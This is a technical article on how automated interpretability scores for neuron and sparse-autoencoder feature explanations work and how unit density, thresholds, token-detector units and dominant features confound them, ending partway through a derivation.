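# How Sparsity and Other Properties of a Unit Confound Automated Explanation Scores

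## How an automated explanation is written and scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the parts of a neural network respond to. One model reads passages of text on which a part of the network was strongly active and writes a short description, such as "days of the week". Another model uses only that description to predict how active the same part will be on other passages, and the accuracy of its predictions is the description's score. Researchers use these scores to judge individual descriptions, and average them over hundreds or thousands of parts to compare whole networks or different ways of dividing a network into parts. A score depends on the quality of the description, but also on how often the part is active, how its activity is spread between weak and strong, and which passages are in the test. An average can therefore rise even if the descriptions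 are no better.

### Neurons, directions and features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several others and outputs one number. OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 such neurons each, or 307,200 in total.

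Neurons are the obvious units to explain because the network is already divided into them. But many are polysemantic, which means they activate in several unrelated contexts, so no short description fits them. One remedy is to explain a direction, which is a weighted sum of the activations in a layer. Like a neuron, a direction has one value on each token, and well-chosen weights may isolate a concept that no single neuron represents.

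A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that searches for many such directions at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one with a single hidden layer. It turns a vector of activations x into a vector c, usually a longer one, and then rebuilds x from c as well as it can:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

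ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector x̂. The second, weighted by α, penalises the total size of the entries of c, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Each entry of c is the activation of one feature, and the matching row of M is that feature's direction.

Neurons, directions and SAE features all count as units here because each gives one number per token, so the same procedure can score any of them. Unlike SAE features, directions can take negative values, and Cunningham and colleagues set the negative values of random directions to zero before scoring them.

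People used to work out what a neuron does by reading the passages that activate it. OpenAI automated this work in 2023, saying that it took too much labour to extend to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Its longer-term aim was to detect safety problems, such as dishonesty, that might not be apparent from a model's outputs. SAEs have since increased the amount of labelling needed, because they can have millions of features. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with its own methods and an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

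### The pipeline of 2023

The procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. Automatic descriptions of neurons in vision models already existed, but the OpenAI team generated and scored descriptions for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL (the MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's activations separately). The procedure uses three models: the subject model, here GPT-2 XL, which is the one being studied; the explainer, which writes a description of a neuron; and the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activations from that description. OpenAI used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

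Take one neuron. The first step is to run a large sample of text through the subject model and record the neuron's activation on every token. The sample, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, consisted of 60,000 random excerpts from the model's training data, each 64 tokens long. (Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000.)

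The program then picks out excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations and shows five of them to the explainer, as a list with one token and its activation on each line. The activations appear as whole numbers from 0 to 10. The explainer's answer, a phrase or a sentence, is the explanation.

The format of this list can affect the score a good deal. Lee and colleagues replaced it with the plain excerpt, followed by the tokens on which the neuron was most active. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the mean score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the two formats did about equally well. The score therefore depends partly on how well the explainer reads its examples, and a neuron that behaves regularly can score low because the explainer is weak.

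In the third step the simulator receives the explanation and a new excerpt, without the activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The last step compares these predictions with the truth. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here sᵢ is the simulated activation on token i, tᵢ is the true activation, and s̄ and t̄ are their means over all tokens in the test.

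Suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and the test text is the eight tokens "The shop opens on Monday and closes Friday". Suppose the neuron responds strongly to "Monday", weakly to "Friday" and, for some unrelated reason, to "opens". Both columns of activations below have a mean of 2.

| Token | True | Simulated | True minus mean | Simulated minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
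| The | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| shop | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| opens | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| on | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Monday | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| and | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| closes | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Friday | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The products add up to 64. The squared deviations add up to 88 for the true activations and 96 for the simulated ones, so r = 64/√(88 × 96), or about 0.70. "Monday" contributes 48 of the 64. The five tokens with a zero in both columns contribute another 20, because correctly predicting zero activation also raises the score. Halving every simulated value would leave the score at 0.70, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The simulator has to match the pattern of the activations but not their size. If it predicted the same value for every token, its column would have no variation and r would be undefined.

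The score runs from −1 to 1, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) treats 0 as chance. Most real scores are well below 0.70. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI said that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. The first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The explanation that scored 0.55 was about the letter "W" and words that begin with it. The explanation that scored −0.11, "actions performed by a subject or object", would be hard for anyone to use.

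### Which passages go into the test

Huang and colleagues describe a short test that uses ten 64-token excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random, for a total of 640 tokens. This mixture is called top-and-random sampling. Random-only sampling draws all the excerpts at random.

Random-only sampling is the more natural test, since it measures how well the explanation predicts the unit's activations on ordinary text, and Cunningham and colleagues prefer it in principle. But many units are rarely active. A unit's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and a unit with low density is called sparse. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations and statistics for units, lists one feature with a density of 0.005%. In 640 random tokens, such a feature would be active on 640 × 0.00005 = 0.032 tokens on average, so it would take about thirty tests to find one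 active token. In a test with no active tokens, every true activation is zero and the correlation is undefined. Including the top excerpts ensures that the sample contains active tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues also required that even the random fragments show some variation in the unit's activation, and they gave no score to any unit that varied on fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments. Their average scores therefore exclude the rarest features.

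OpenAI also used the mixture because some neurons are polysemantic. A neuron with five unrelated meanings may have no simple explanation over all text, but one explanation may still fit its strongest activations. Atkinson and Feucht describe the top-and-random score as a test of the method that assumes someone has solved polysemanticity. However, the mixture biases the score because it contains far more strong activations than ordinary text does, and top-and-random scores are well above random-only ones.

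Bills and colleagues also used the score in reverse, to choose the unit. They started from a random direction, obtained a good explanation of it, held the simulated activations fixed and shifted the direction's weights so as to increase the correlation. Then they wrote a new explanation and repeated the process. In layer 10 the final directions had a mean top-and-random score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. That is a sensible way to look for explainable directions, but the explainer was GPT-4 throughout. Most of the gain must have come from the change of unit. (OpenAI also obtained higher scores by training subject models with different activation functions.)

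### Ablation scoring

A correlation compares activations as numbers and takes no account of what they do in the network. Ablation scoring does, by putting the simulated activations back into the subject model. The experimenter runs the model normally on a text x and records its probabilities for the next token at every position; call these m(x). A second run overwrites the neuron n with the simulated activations s(x). A third run holds the neuron at its mean activation μ, whatever the text. The score compares the damage from the two replacements:

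ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over the positions in the text. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. E is the average over texts.

If the simulated activations leave the model's predictions unchanged, the numerator is zero and the score is 1. If they change the predictions by 0.002 on average and the mean activation changes them by 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Using the neuron's mean activation every time scores 0, and a misleading explanation can score below zero. Unlike the correlation, this score depends on the size of the simulated activations, so the simulator's scale of 0 to 10 has to be converted into the neuron's own units before the second run.

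Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard of the two methods, but it takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues relied mostly on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. An explanation could in theory help a simulator through some code that no human reader would follow, so they also compared the correlation scores with human judgments, and people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

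### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is also expensive, because the simulator has to process every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with the open model Llama 70b. OpenAI's faster variant of simulation, which needs access to the simulator's internal probabilities, cost $3,600. The slower variant, in which the simulator writes out a number for each token in turn, cost $18,700. Two newer tests from EleutherAI, detection and fuzzing, cost $588 and $676.

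Besides cost, Paulo and colleagues were motivated by the view that an explanation should work as a classifier that separates the passages that activate a feature from those that do not. An SAE feature is inactive nearly all the time, so predicting its average active strength whenever it is active, and zero otherwise, could already account for most of the variation in its activations.

Detection applies this idea to whole passages. A model reads the explanation and a handful of passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI's 2024 version used 50 passages that activated the feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages that did not. A model that always answered "active" would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive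 ones. Always answering "active" then scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Van der Ben and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model rates a random active passage above a random inactive one. Guessing again scores 0.5.

Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether they are the ones the feature responds to. EleutherAI took seven active passages from each tenth of the range and marked the right tokens in five of them and the wrong tokens in the other two. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* instead puts the wrong marks on random tokens in 100 passages where the feature is not active, so the model may be able to answer from the subject of the passage without looking at the marks. Both versions report balanced accuracy, so guessing scores 0.5 in either.

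Fuzzing and detection reveal different faults in an explanation. An explanation that names the right token but omits the necessary context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the token is common. Detection is less strict about position, since an explanation can pass by describing the right kind of passage without naming the right word.

| Score | What the model predicts | Chance level | What earns it |
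|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation on each token | 0 | Predictions unrelated to the true activations |
| Ablation | Activation on each token, tested by its effect on the output | 0 | The unit's mean activation |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the unit | 0.5 | Guessing |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marks are on the right tokens | 0.5 | Guessing |

A score of 0.6 is respectable for simulation but close to worthless for detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that scored 0.6 on detection. It makes the model produce words about reputation and has no simple description in terms of its input.

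The scores broadly agree. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. That is too few explanations to conclude that fuzzing is the best of the three.

Detection and fuzzing have since become the usual scores for SAE features. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes EleutherAI's library Delphi, which computes both, as the current standard for labelling these features. In July 2026 van der Ben and colleagues still examined simulation, alongside detection, fuzzing and a fourth score, purity. To measure purity, a model grades passages by how well they fit the explanation, and the experimenter checks whether the best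 fits also have the highest activations. Neuronpedia still uses OpenAI's original prompt for writing explanations, with newer models, under the name *oai_token-act-pair*. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose evaluating features without a written explanation, but they note that most evaluations still begin with a single sentence and test how well it predicts activations.

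### Density and L0

The word "sparsity" has two meanings in this literature. Density is a property of one unit, the share of tokens on which it is active. L0 is a property of one token, the number of features in an SAE's dictionary (its full set of features) that are active on it. Researchers usually report L0 as an average over many tokens. The two are connected, because adding up the densities of all the features gives the average L0. It follows that

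mean density = average L0 / number of features

Neuronpedia lists an SAE for Google's model Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features and an average L0 of 102, which gives a mean density of 0.62%. One of the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, for the larger Gemma 2 9B, has about 131,000 features and an average L0 of 51, which gives a mean density of 0.04%. The second density is a sixteenth of the first because half as many features are active on each token and the dictionary is eight times as large.

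A single feature's density can also be far from the dictionary's average. In a dictionary of four features with an average L0 of 1, each feature might be active on 25% of tokens, or one might be active on 97% and the other three on 1% each. Explanations are scored one feature at a time, so density affects the scores more directly than L0 does, and two dictionaries with the same L0 can give the explainer and the simulator very different units.

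## OpenAI's activation-function experiment and three readings of a higher score

In 2023 OpenAI found several ways to raise its explanation scores. One was to have GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to an explanation, then revise the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. Another was to have a more capable model write the explanations, which raised scores on average. A third was to change the architecture of the model being explained. The first two methods leave the neuron unchanged, so a higher score suggests a better explanation. Changing the architecture produces different neurons, which can score higher even if GPT-4 is no better at explaining them.

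### Three cases in which the unit changed

An activation function is the formula that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. Bills and colleagues found that training models with different activation functions improved explanation scores. Their paper's credits mention a "sparse activation function" suggested by Gabriel Goh. Such a function makes a neuron's output zero, or nearly zero, on more tokens, so it lowers the neuron's density and may also change its meaning. Interpreting the gain would require knowing how far density fell and whether the new models still predicted text as well as the old ones.

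OpenAI's search for explainable directions also changed the unit, from individual neurons to directions, and raised the layer-10 average score from 0.147 to 0.718. According to Atkinson and Feucht, only about 1.5% of individual neurons score above 0.718. Some gap was certain, because OpenAI had optimised the directions for the score and nobody had selected the neurons. But the gap is very large, and a little algebra helps to explain it.

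Let a be the list of neuron activations on a token and w the direction's weights, so that the direction's value is wᵀa. Hold the simulated activations s fixed, as OpenAI did. The correlation between the two is

r(w) = wᵀc / (σₛ √(wᵀCw))

where C is the covariance matrix of the neurons, c lists each neuron's covariance with s, and σₛ is the standard deviation of s. The weights that maximise r are proportional to C⁻¹c, which are the weights of an ordinary linear regression of s on the neurons. OpenAI moved towards them by following the gradient. In effect, GPT-4 wrote down how a unit for some concept ought to behave, and the optimiser looked for the mixture of 6,400 neurons that behaved most like that. A high score then shows that layer 10 contains the information needed to reproduce GPT-4's predictions. It doesn't show that later layers read that particular mixture.

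The optimisation probably changed the distribution of activations too. GPT-4's predictions for a narrow concept are zero on most tokens and high on a few, so a direction that matches them will be nearly constant except on those few tokens, where it will be high. The directions may therefore have become both more meaningful and more like sparse units.

In OpenAI's third case, scores fell as the subject model got larger; Atkinson and Feucht write that they "plummet." OpenAI suggested this may be because later layers are harder to explain, and scores do fall with depth. If that is the only reason, the average can drop even if neurons at a given depth are no harder to explain. As a hypothetical example, if neurons in the first 12 layers of any model scored 0.30 and all later ones scored 0.10, a 12-layer model would average 0.30. A 48-layer model with equally wide layers would average (12 × 0.30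 + 36 × 0.10)/48 = 0.15, even though its first 12 layers scored the same as the smaller model's.

### Better explanations, simpler units, easier tests

A higher score can mean that the explanation is more accurate, that the unit is simpler to describe, or that the test is easier to pass. To keep these apart, it helps to write the score as

score = B + q(A − B)

B is the score of a predictor that uses no information about what this unit responds to. A, the attainable score, is the highest that any one-sentence explanation could achieve with this simulator and this test. q is the fraction of the distance from B to A that the actual explanation covers. The formula only defines q, but it shows how a rise in the score can have three causes. All the numbers below are invented.

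| What changed | B | A | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| More accurate explanation | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Simpler unit | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Easier test | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A score can be higher for three reasons. The explanation may be more accurate, meaning that it is closer to the best one-sentence explanation available for the same unit and test. The unit may be simpler, so one sentence can capture more of its behaviour. Or the test may be easier, so the same knowledge about the unit results in a higher score.

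An easier test can raise A as well as B, for instance by leaving out the passages on which every short explanation fails, so a rise in A doesn't prove that the unit is simpler. Researchers also can't observe A directly. They can only look for better explanations and see how high the score goes. GPT-4's explanations aren't the best possible, because OpenAI found that people wrote better ones. A also depends on the simulator, since a weak simulator will give a low score even to a perfect explanation. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators improve with size but had not reached human performance.

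### From "scores rose" to "the model is more interpretable"

It is tempting to go straight from the activation-function result to the conclusion that some architectures are more interpretable than others. Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. The mean score rose when the activation function changed.
2. The test was equally hard for both sets of neurons, and the explainer and simulator did the same job on both.
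3. So GPT-4 explained the new neurons more accurately, or the new neurons are simpler to describe.
4. Someone who can describe when a neuron is active understands what it contributes to the network.
5. The new network predicts text as well as the old one, and no more of its work takes place outside the scored neurons.
6. So the new network is more interpretable.

OpenAI's result shows only that the mean score rose. Any further interpretation needs separate support, including the assumption that the explainer worked the same way on both sets of neurons. For sparse neurons, OpenAI's explainer prompt gives the usual list of tokens and activations, then repeats it with the zeros left out. If a new activation function makes more neurons sparse, more of them get this longer prompt. GPT-4 might then write better explanations because the relevant tokens are easier to spot, and the score would rise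 for a reason unrelated to how the network represents information.

Lee and colleagues tested a related format that shows the plain text with its highly active tokens in brackets, then lists those tokens with their activation values, omitting the zeros. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the mean score from 0.096 to 0.109 on random neurons, and from 0.242 to 0.279 on neurons that already had an OpenAI score above 0.35. With GPT-4, the scores went from 0.121 to 0.122 and from 0.228 to 0.222, and neither change was significant. So the special prompt probably accounts for little of any gain when GPT-4 is the explainer. With a weaker explainer, a change of format alone might raise the score by about 15%. Lee and colleagues did not separate their neurons by density, though, and the effect could be larger for the sparsest ones.

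The other assumptions fail in different circumstances, and three hard cases show how.

### A unit passed through a threshold

For any unit f, we can define a new unit g that equals f when f is above some threshold and is zero otherwise. Since the explainer receives the excerpts with the strongest activations, it will receive the same five excerpts for g as for f, with some small activations replaced by zeros. It may well write an identical explanation for both.

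The score can change anyway, because the simulated activations are now compared with different true ones. For some unrelated reason, the neuron in the "days of the week" example responded to "opens", which the explanation had failed to predict. A threshold could remove that response, but it could also remove the weak response to "Friday", which the explanation had predicted correctly. Whether the score goes up or down depends on the balance between these two effects, but either way we have learned nothing more about the network.

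If a researcher applied the threshold, the network still uses f, including its weak activations, so an explanation of g covers only part of what f does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that the highest activations account for little of a neuron's causal effect. It also cites work that found explanations based only on the highest activations easy to manipulate. A threshold can therefore improve the score while discarding most of the neuron's effect.

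If the threshold is part of the network's own activation function, later layers receive g, not the weak values of f. Then g is the real unit, and an explanation of g leaves nothing out. A sparse activation function that sets weak values to exactly zero works this way, so it can make the unit itself simpler. Applying the same threshold only during scoring can make the test easier without changing the unit.

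In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a negative bias b acts as a threshold, since a feature is active only when its direction's value is greater than −b. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested whether SAE features outscore neurons merely because of this threshold, using Pythia-70M, a small language model from EleutherAI. The learned features had higher top-and-random scores than every baseline, even when the experimenters removed the bias and used only the directions. This is evidence against attributing every gain to thresholds, although the experiment covered only two places in one very small model.

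### A unit that detects one token

Suppose a neuron is active only on the token "Monday". The neuron is as simple as a neuron can be, and the explanation "the token 'Monday'" is accurate, so a competent simulator will rightly score close to 1. But the explanation adds little to what a researcher could have found by sorting the neuron's activations by token, and it doesn't show how the network uses the information that the current token is "Monday".

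OpenAI described most neurons that scored at least 0.8 as not very interesting, and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't understand. The researchers also compared their explanations with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token and predicts that average wherever the token appears. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, used comparisons with token baselines like this one to find neurons that do something less trivial, including some that respond to similes.

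A lookup table can score well even on a neuron that depends on context. If its averages are exact, its correlation with the true activations is

r = √[Var(average activation of the token) / Var(activation)]

This is the square root of the share of variance that the token's identity accounts for. For the "Monday" neuron, the share and the score are both 1. Suppose another neuron is active at a constant strength on the word "bank", but only when the word refers to a financial institution, which is half the time. If "bank" makes up a small fraction p of all tokens, the share of variance is (1 − p)/(2 − p), or nearly one half, and the table scores about 0.71. The explanation "the word 'bank'" would get the same score, which is higher than the scores of the great majority of OpenAI's explanations, even though it omits the only interesting thing this neuron does, which is to distinguish the two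 meanings.

An architecture that produces more single-token neurons will therefore raise the average score, and the rise will reflect a real increase in neurons with short, accurate descriptions. But people won't necessarily understand the network better, because its scored layer could contain only token detectors while all the difficult computation happens elsewhere.

### Complexity outside the scored units

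OpenAI's scores cover only the MLP neurons, not the connections between them or the attention heads, which move information between tokens. OpenAI hoped eventually to explain whole circuits, in which neurons and attention heads work together to produce a behaviour. Until explanations cover those circuits, a model's average score can improve if its neurons do less and other parts do more.

The complexity can also stay within the neurons, in activations too small for anyone to notice. Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret with an activation function called SoLU (softmax linear unit), which replaces the more usual GeLU. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post on LessWrong, gives the formula:

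SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest input a disproportionate share. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their shares are about 0.870, 0.043, 0.043 and 0.043. Multiplying each input by its share gives outputs of about 3.48, 0.043, 0.043 and 0.043. The strongest neuron has 4 times the input of each of the others and about 80 times the output.

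The three small outputs are not zero, however, so a later layer with large enough weights can multiply them back up and use them. If one of those neurons reaches 3.48 on the token that activates it most, its 0.043 here rounds to 0 on the 0-to-10 scale given to the explainer. The simulation score uses the exact value, but such a small number hardly affects a correlation. Anthropic's researchers suspected something like this. They thought SoLU made some features line up with neurons, while many others, also essential to the model's performance, did not line up and were arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could mistakenly think they understood everything.

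Averages are also misleading when a few units account for much of the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. Across the SAEs they examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features made up a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest, but an average that counts every feature equally gives them almost no weight.

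For example, if 9,990 features score 0.50 and the ten dominant ones score 0.10, the plain average is 0.4996. If the ten dominant features carry 30% of the activation, weighting each score by its feature's share gives 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.38. Dominance also tends to rise as L0 falls, as Zhang and Wang found for 17 of 18 combinations of architecture and dictionary size in SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small. They leave open whether pressure towards sparsity splits features into finer ones or mainly silences minor features and concentrates the computation in a few large ones. If it mainly concentrates the computation, the average score could improve while the features that matter most become harder to explain.

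### Is a sparser unit really simpler?

One could object that correcting scores for density removes part of the improvement researchers were trying to measure. The usual complaint about neurons is that they respond to many unrelated things. A neuron that responds to fewer things will usually be active less often, so we would expect low density if an architecture succeeded in separating concepts.

The objection is a good one, and it is strongest for models with built-in sparsity. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues apply a TopK function to the output of each layer, keeping only the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. They report that the model keeps its original abilities and offers interpretability similar to an SAE's, without the need to train one afterwards. The discarded values do not reach later layers through that output, so the charge that someone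 has merely hidden the weak activations doesn't apply.

But density doesn't determine how simple a unit is. A unit that is active on every occurrence of "the" is dense but can be described in three words. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that is active on only about 0.01% of tokens but needs two unrelated descriptions, because it responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. A threshold may make a polysemantic neuron simpler by removing its weaker meanings and leaving a single one. It may just as well remove the weaker examples of every meaning and leave the mixture as it was. Low density therefore suggests that a unit is simple but doesn't establish it.

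### Evidence that would separate the readings

The easiest check for an activation-function experiment would be to threshold the old model's neurons until their densities match those of the new model's neurons, then explain and score them again. If the old neurons gain as much as the new ones did, there is no need to suppose that the new activation function reorganised the network's concepts. If a gap remains, density alone can't explain it. The bias experiment on Pythia-70M was a rough version of this test in reverse. It removed the threshold from the learned features, and the gap remained.

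Matching densities would not show whether the thresholded neurons had become simpler or only easier to score, but counterexamples would help. GPT-4 can propose passages on which an explanation might fail, as it did when OpenAI had it revise explanations, and the experimenter can run them through the subject model. The predictions should stay accurate on these passages if the unit is simple and the explanation is right. They should get noticeably worse if the original test was just easy, as they would for the Socrates feature on text that mentions Los Angeles.

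Units whose correct explanation is known would show directly how density affects the score. OpenAI made a small set of "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns written by hand to fit a particular role. Lee and colleagues used 19 of them to measure how closely GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recovered the intended role, comparing the meaning of each explanation with that of the correct answer. One could make several versions of each puzzle with the same role but different densities. The correct explanation would be the same for every version, so any difference in its simulation score would have to come from the test.

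None of these checks would reveal complexity that had moved out of the scored units. Detecting it requires measuring what the network does. Ablation scoring is one option, because it counts a neuron's weak activations in proportion to their effect on the output. Scoring one neuron at a time could still miss work that has moved to an attention head, so a stricter test would replace a whole layer of neurons at once and also report how well the original model predicts text.

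OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* doesn't use written explanations. For each of several simple algorithmic tasks, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task and looked at how simple that circuit was. Bigger and sparser models were more capable and had simpler circuits. Since the circuit has to perform the task, a model can't do well on this measure by moving the difficult part elsewhere. However, these models have sparse weights rather than sparse activations. As *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, activation sparsity makes each feature active only occasionally, whereas weight sparsity sets most of the network's weights to zero and so limits which parts can interact. The circuits are good evidence that sparse weights make simple behaviours easier to trace, but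 they don't show whether the sparse activation function of 2023 did the same.

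## How firing rate and activation distribution limit the correlation

Two units can have equally accurate explanations and still get different simulation scores, because one is active more often or its activations vary more in strength. Both effects follow from the definition of the Pearson correlation and are easiest to derive for a simulator that makes only two predictions, active or inactive. Real simulators predict numbers from 0 to 10, but many explanations indicate little more than whether the unit should be active. "Days of the week", for example, gives no reason to predict a higher number for "Monday" than for "Friday".

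### A formula for yes-or-no predictions

Suppose the simulator predicts 1 on some tokens, which it flags as active, and 0 on the rest. From here on, q is the share of tokens it flags. Let m₁ be the mean true activation on the flagged tokens, m₀ the mean on the others, and σ the standard deviation of the true activations over the whole test. With E for the average over tokens, the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations s and the true activations t is

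r = (E[st] − E[s]E[t]) / (σₛσ)

Because s is 0 on every unflagged token, E[st] = qm₁. The other two averages are E[s] = q and E[t] = qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀, so the numerator comes to q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀). A column of ones and zeros has standard deviation σₛ = √(q(1 − q)). Dividing gives

r = (m₁ − m₀) × √(q(1 − q)) / σ

The score is the difference between the unit's average activation on the tokens the simulator flags and its average on the rest, measured in standard deviations, times a factor that depends only on the fraction of tokens flagged. That factor is 0.5 if the simulator flags half the tokens and about 0.1 if it flags 1%. In the 1% case, the flagged tokens must average about ten standard deviations above the rest for the score to reach 1.

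Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the same formula and credits it to a 1954 paper by R. F. Tate. Chen applied the formula to a rule that flags only the middle token of each test passage. The rule scored an average of 0.723 over 50 Neuronpedia features, and the formula reproduced every feature's score to about 14 decimal places, as expected of an algebraic identity. The formula doesn't refer to an explanation, so it applies however the flags were produced.

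### False alarms on rare units

Suppose a unit's activation is always 0 or 1, and let p be its density. The simulator flags an active token with probability h (the hit rate) and an inactive token with probability f (the false-alarm rate), so it flags a share q = ph + (1 − p)f of all tokens.

The mean activation on flagged tokens is the fraction of them that are active, ph/q. On the other tokens it is p(1 − h)/(1 − q). The gap between these two works out at p(1 − p)(h − f)/(q(1 − q)), and the standard deviation of the unit is √(p(1 − p)). Putting both into the formula gives

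r = (h − f) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

With h fixed at 0.8 and f at 0.01, the simulator correctly flags 80% of active tokens and wrongly flags 1% of inactive ones. The table gives the expected counts in a million tokens.

| Density | Active tokens | Correct flags | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 0.59 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 0.24 |
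| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.08 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all tokens are inactive at every density in the table. But the number of correct flags falls in proportion to the density. At 10% density there are about nine correct flags for each false alarm, while at 0.1% there are more than twelve false alarms for each correct flag. The simulator's score in the last row is therefore a tenth of its score in the first, even though it is no worse at recognising the unit's concept.

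Misses have a similar effect on units that are nearly always active. At a density of 90%, the same simulator misses 180,000 active tokens per million, more than the 100,000 on which the unit is inactive, so the score is 0.53.

For rare units there is a simple approximation. Recall is the fraction of active tokens that the simulator flags, which is the same as h. Precision is the fraction of flagged tokens that are active. When p and q are both small,

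r ≈ √(precision × recall)

At a density of 0.1% the precision is 800/10,790, or 7.4%, and √(0.074 × 0.8) is 0.24, as in the table.

Precision and recall affect the approximation equally, so on ordinary text the correlation isn't biased towards recall. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, with high recall but low precision. If one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't", this explanation has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, so it scores about 0.32. An explanation that is too narrow, covering a tenth of the active tokens without any false alarms, also scores about 0.32. EleutherAI warns that simulation scoring is biased towards recall, and this bias can appear when a test contains too few inactive tokens for false alarms to show up. Paulo and colleagues write that researchers have traditionally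 run simulation only on passages that activate the feature.

The densities in the table are realistic. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) note in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that firing rates vary across features by many orders of magnitude. A false-alarm rate that is harmless to one feature's score can therefore ruin another's. Paulo and colleagues say that activating examples make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each SAE feature. If a unit is active on 0.01% of tokens, a simulator with a hit rate of 0.8 needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 to score 0.6.

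A simulator cannot avoid the problem by lowering all its predictions by the same factor. If it predicted 1 out of 10 on every flagged token instead of 10 out of 10, the score would be the same, because the correlation ignores scale. It would have to predict lower values for the doubtful tokens than for the certain ones, which requires some way to distinguish them.

### Units that vary in strength

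Now suppose the simulator correctly predicts when the unit is active, but predicts the same value each time it is, even though the unit's actual activations vary in strength. Let μ be the mean of the nonzero activations, and let κ be their standard deviation divided by μ. If the nonzero activations are all equal, κ is 0.

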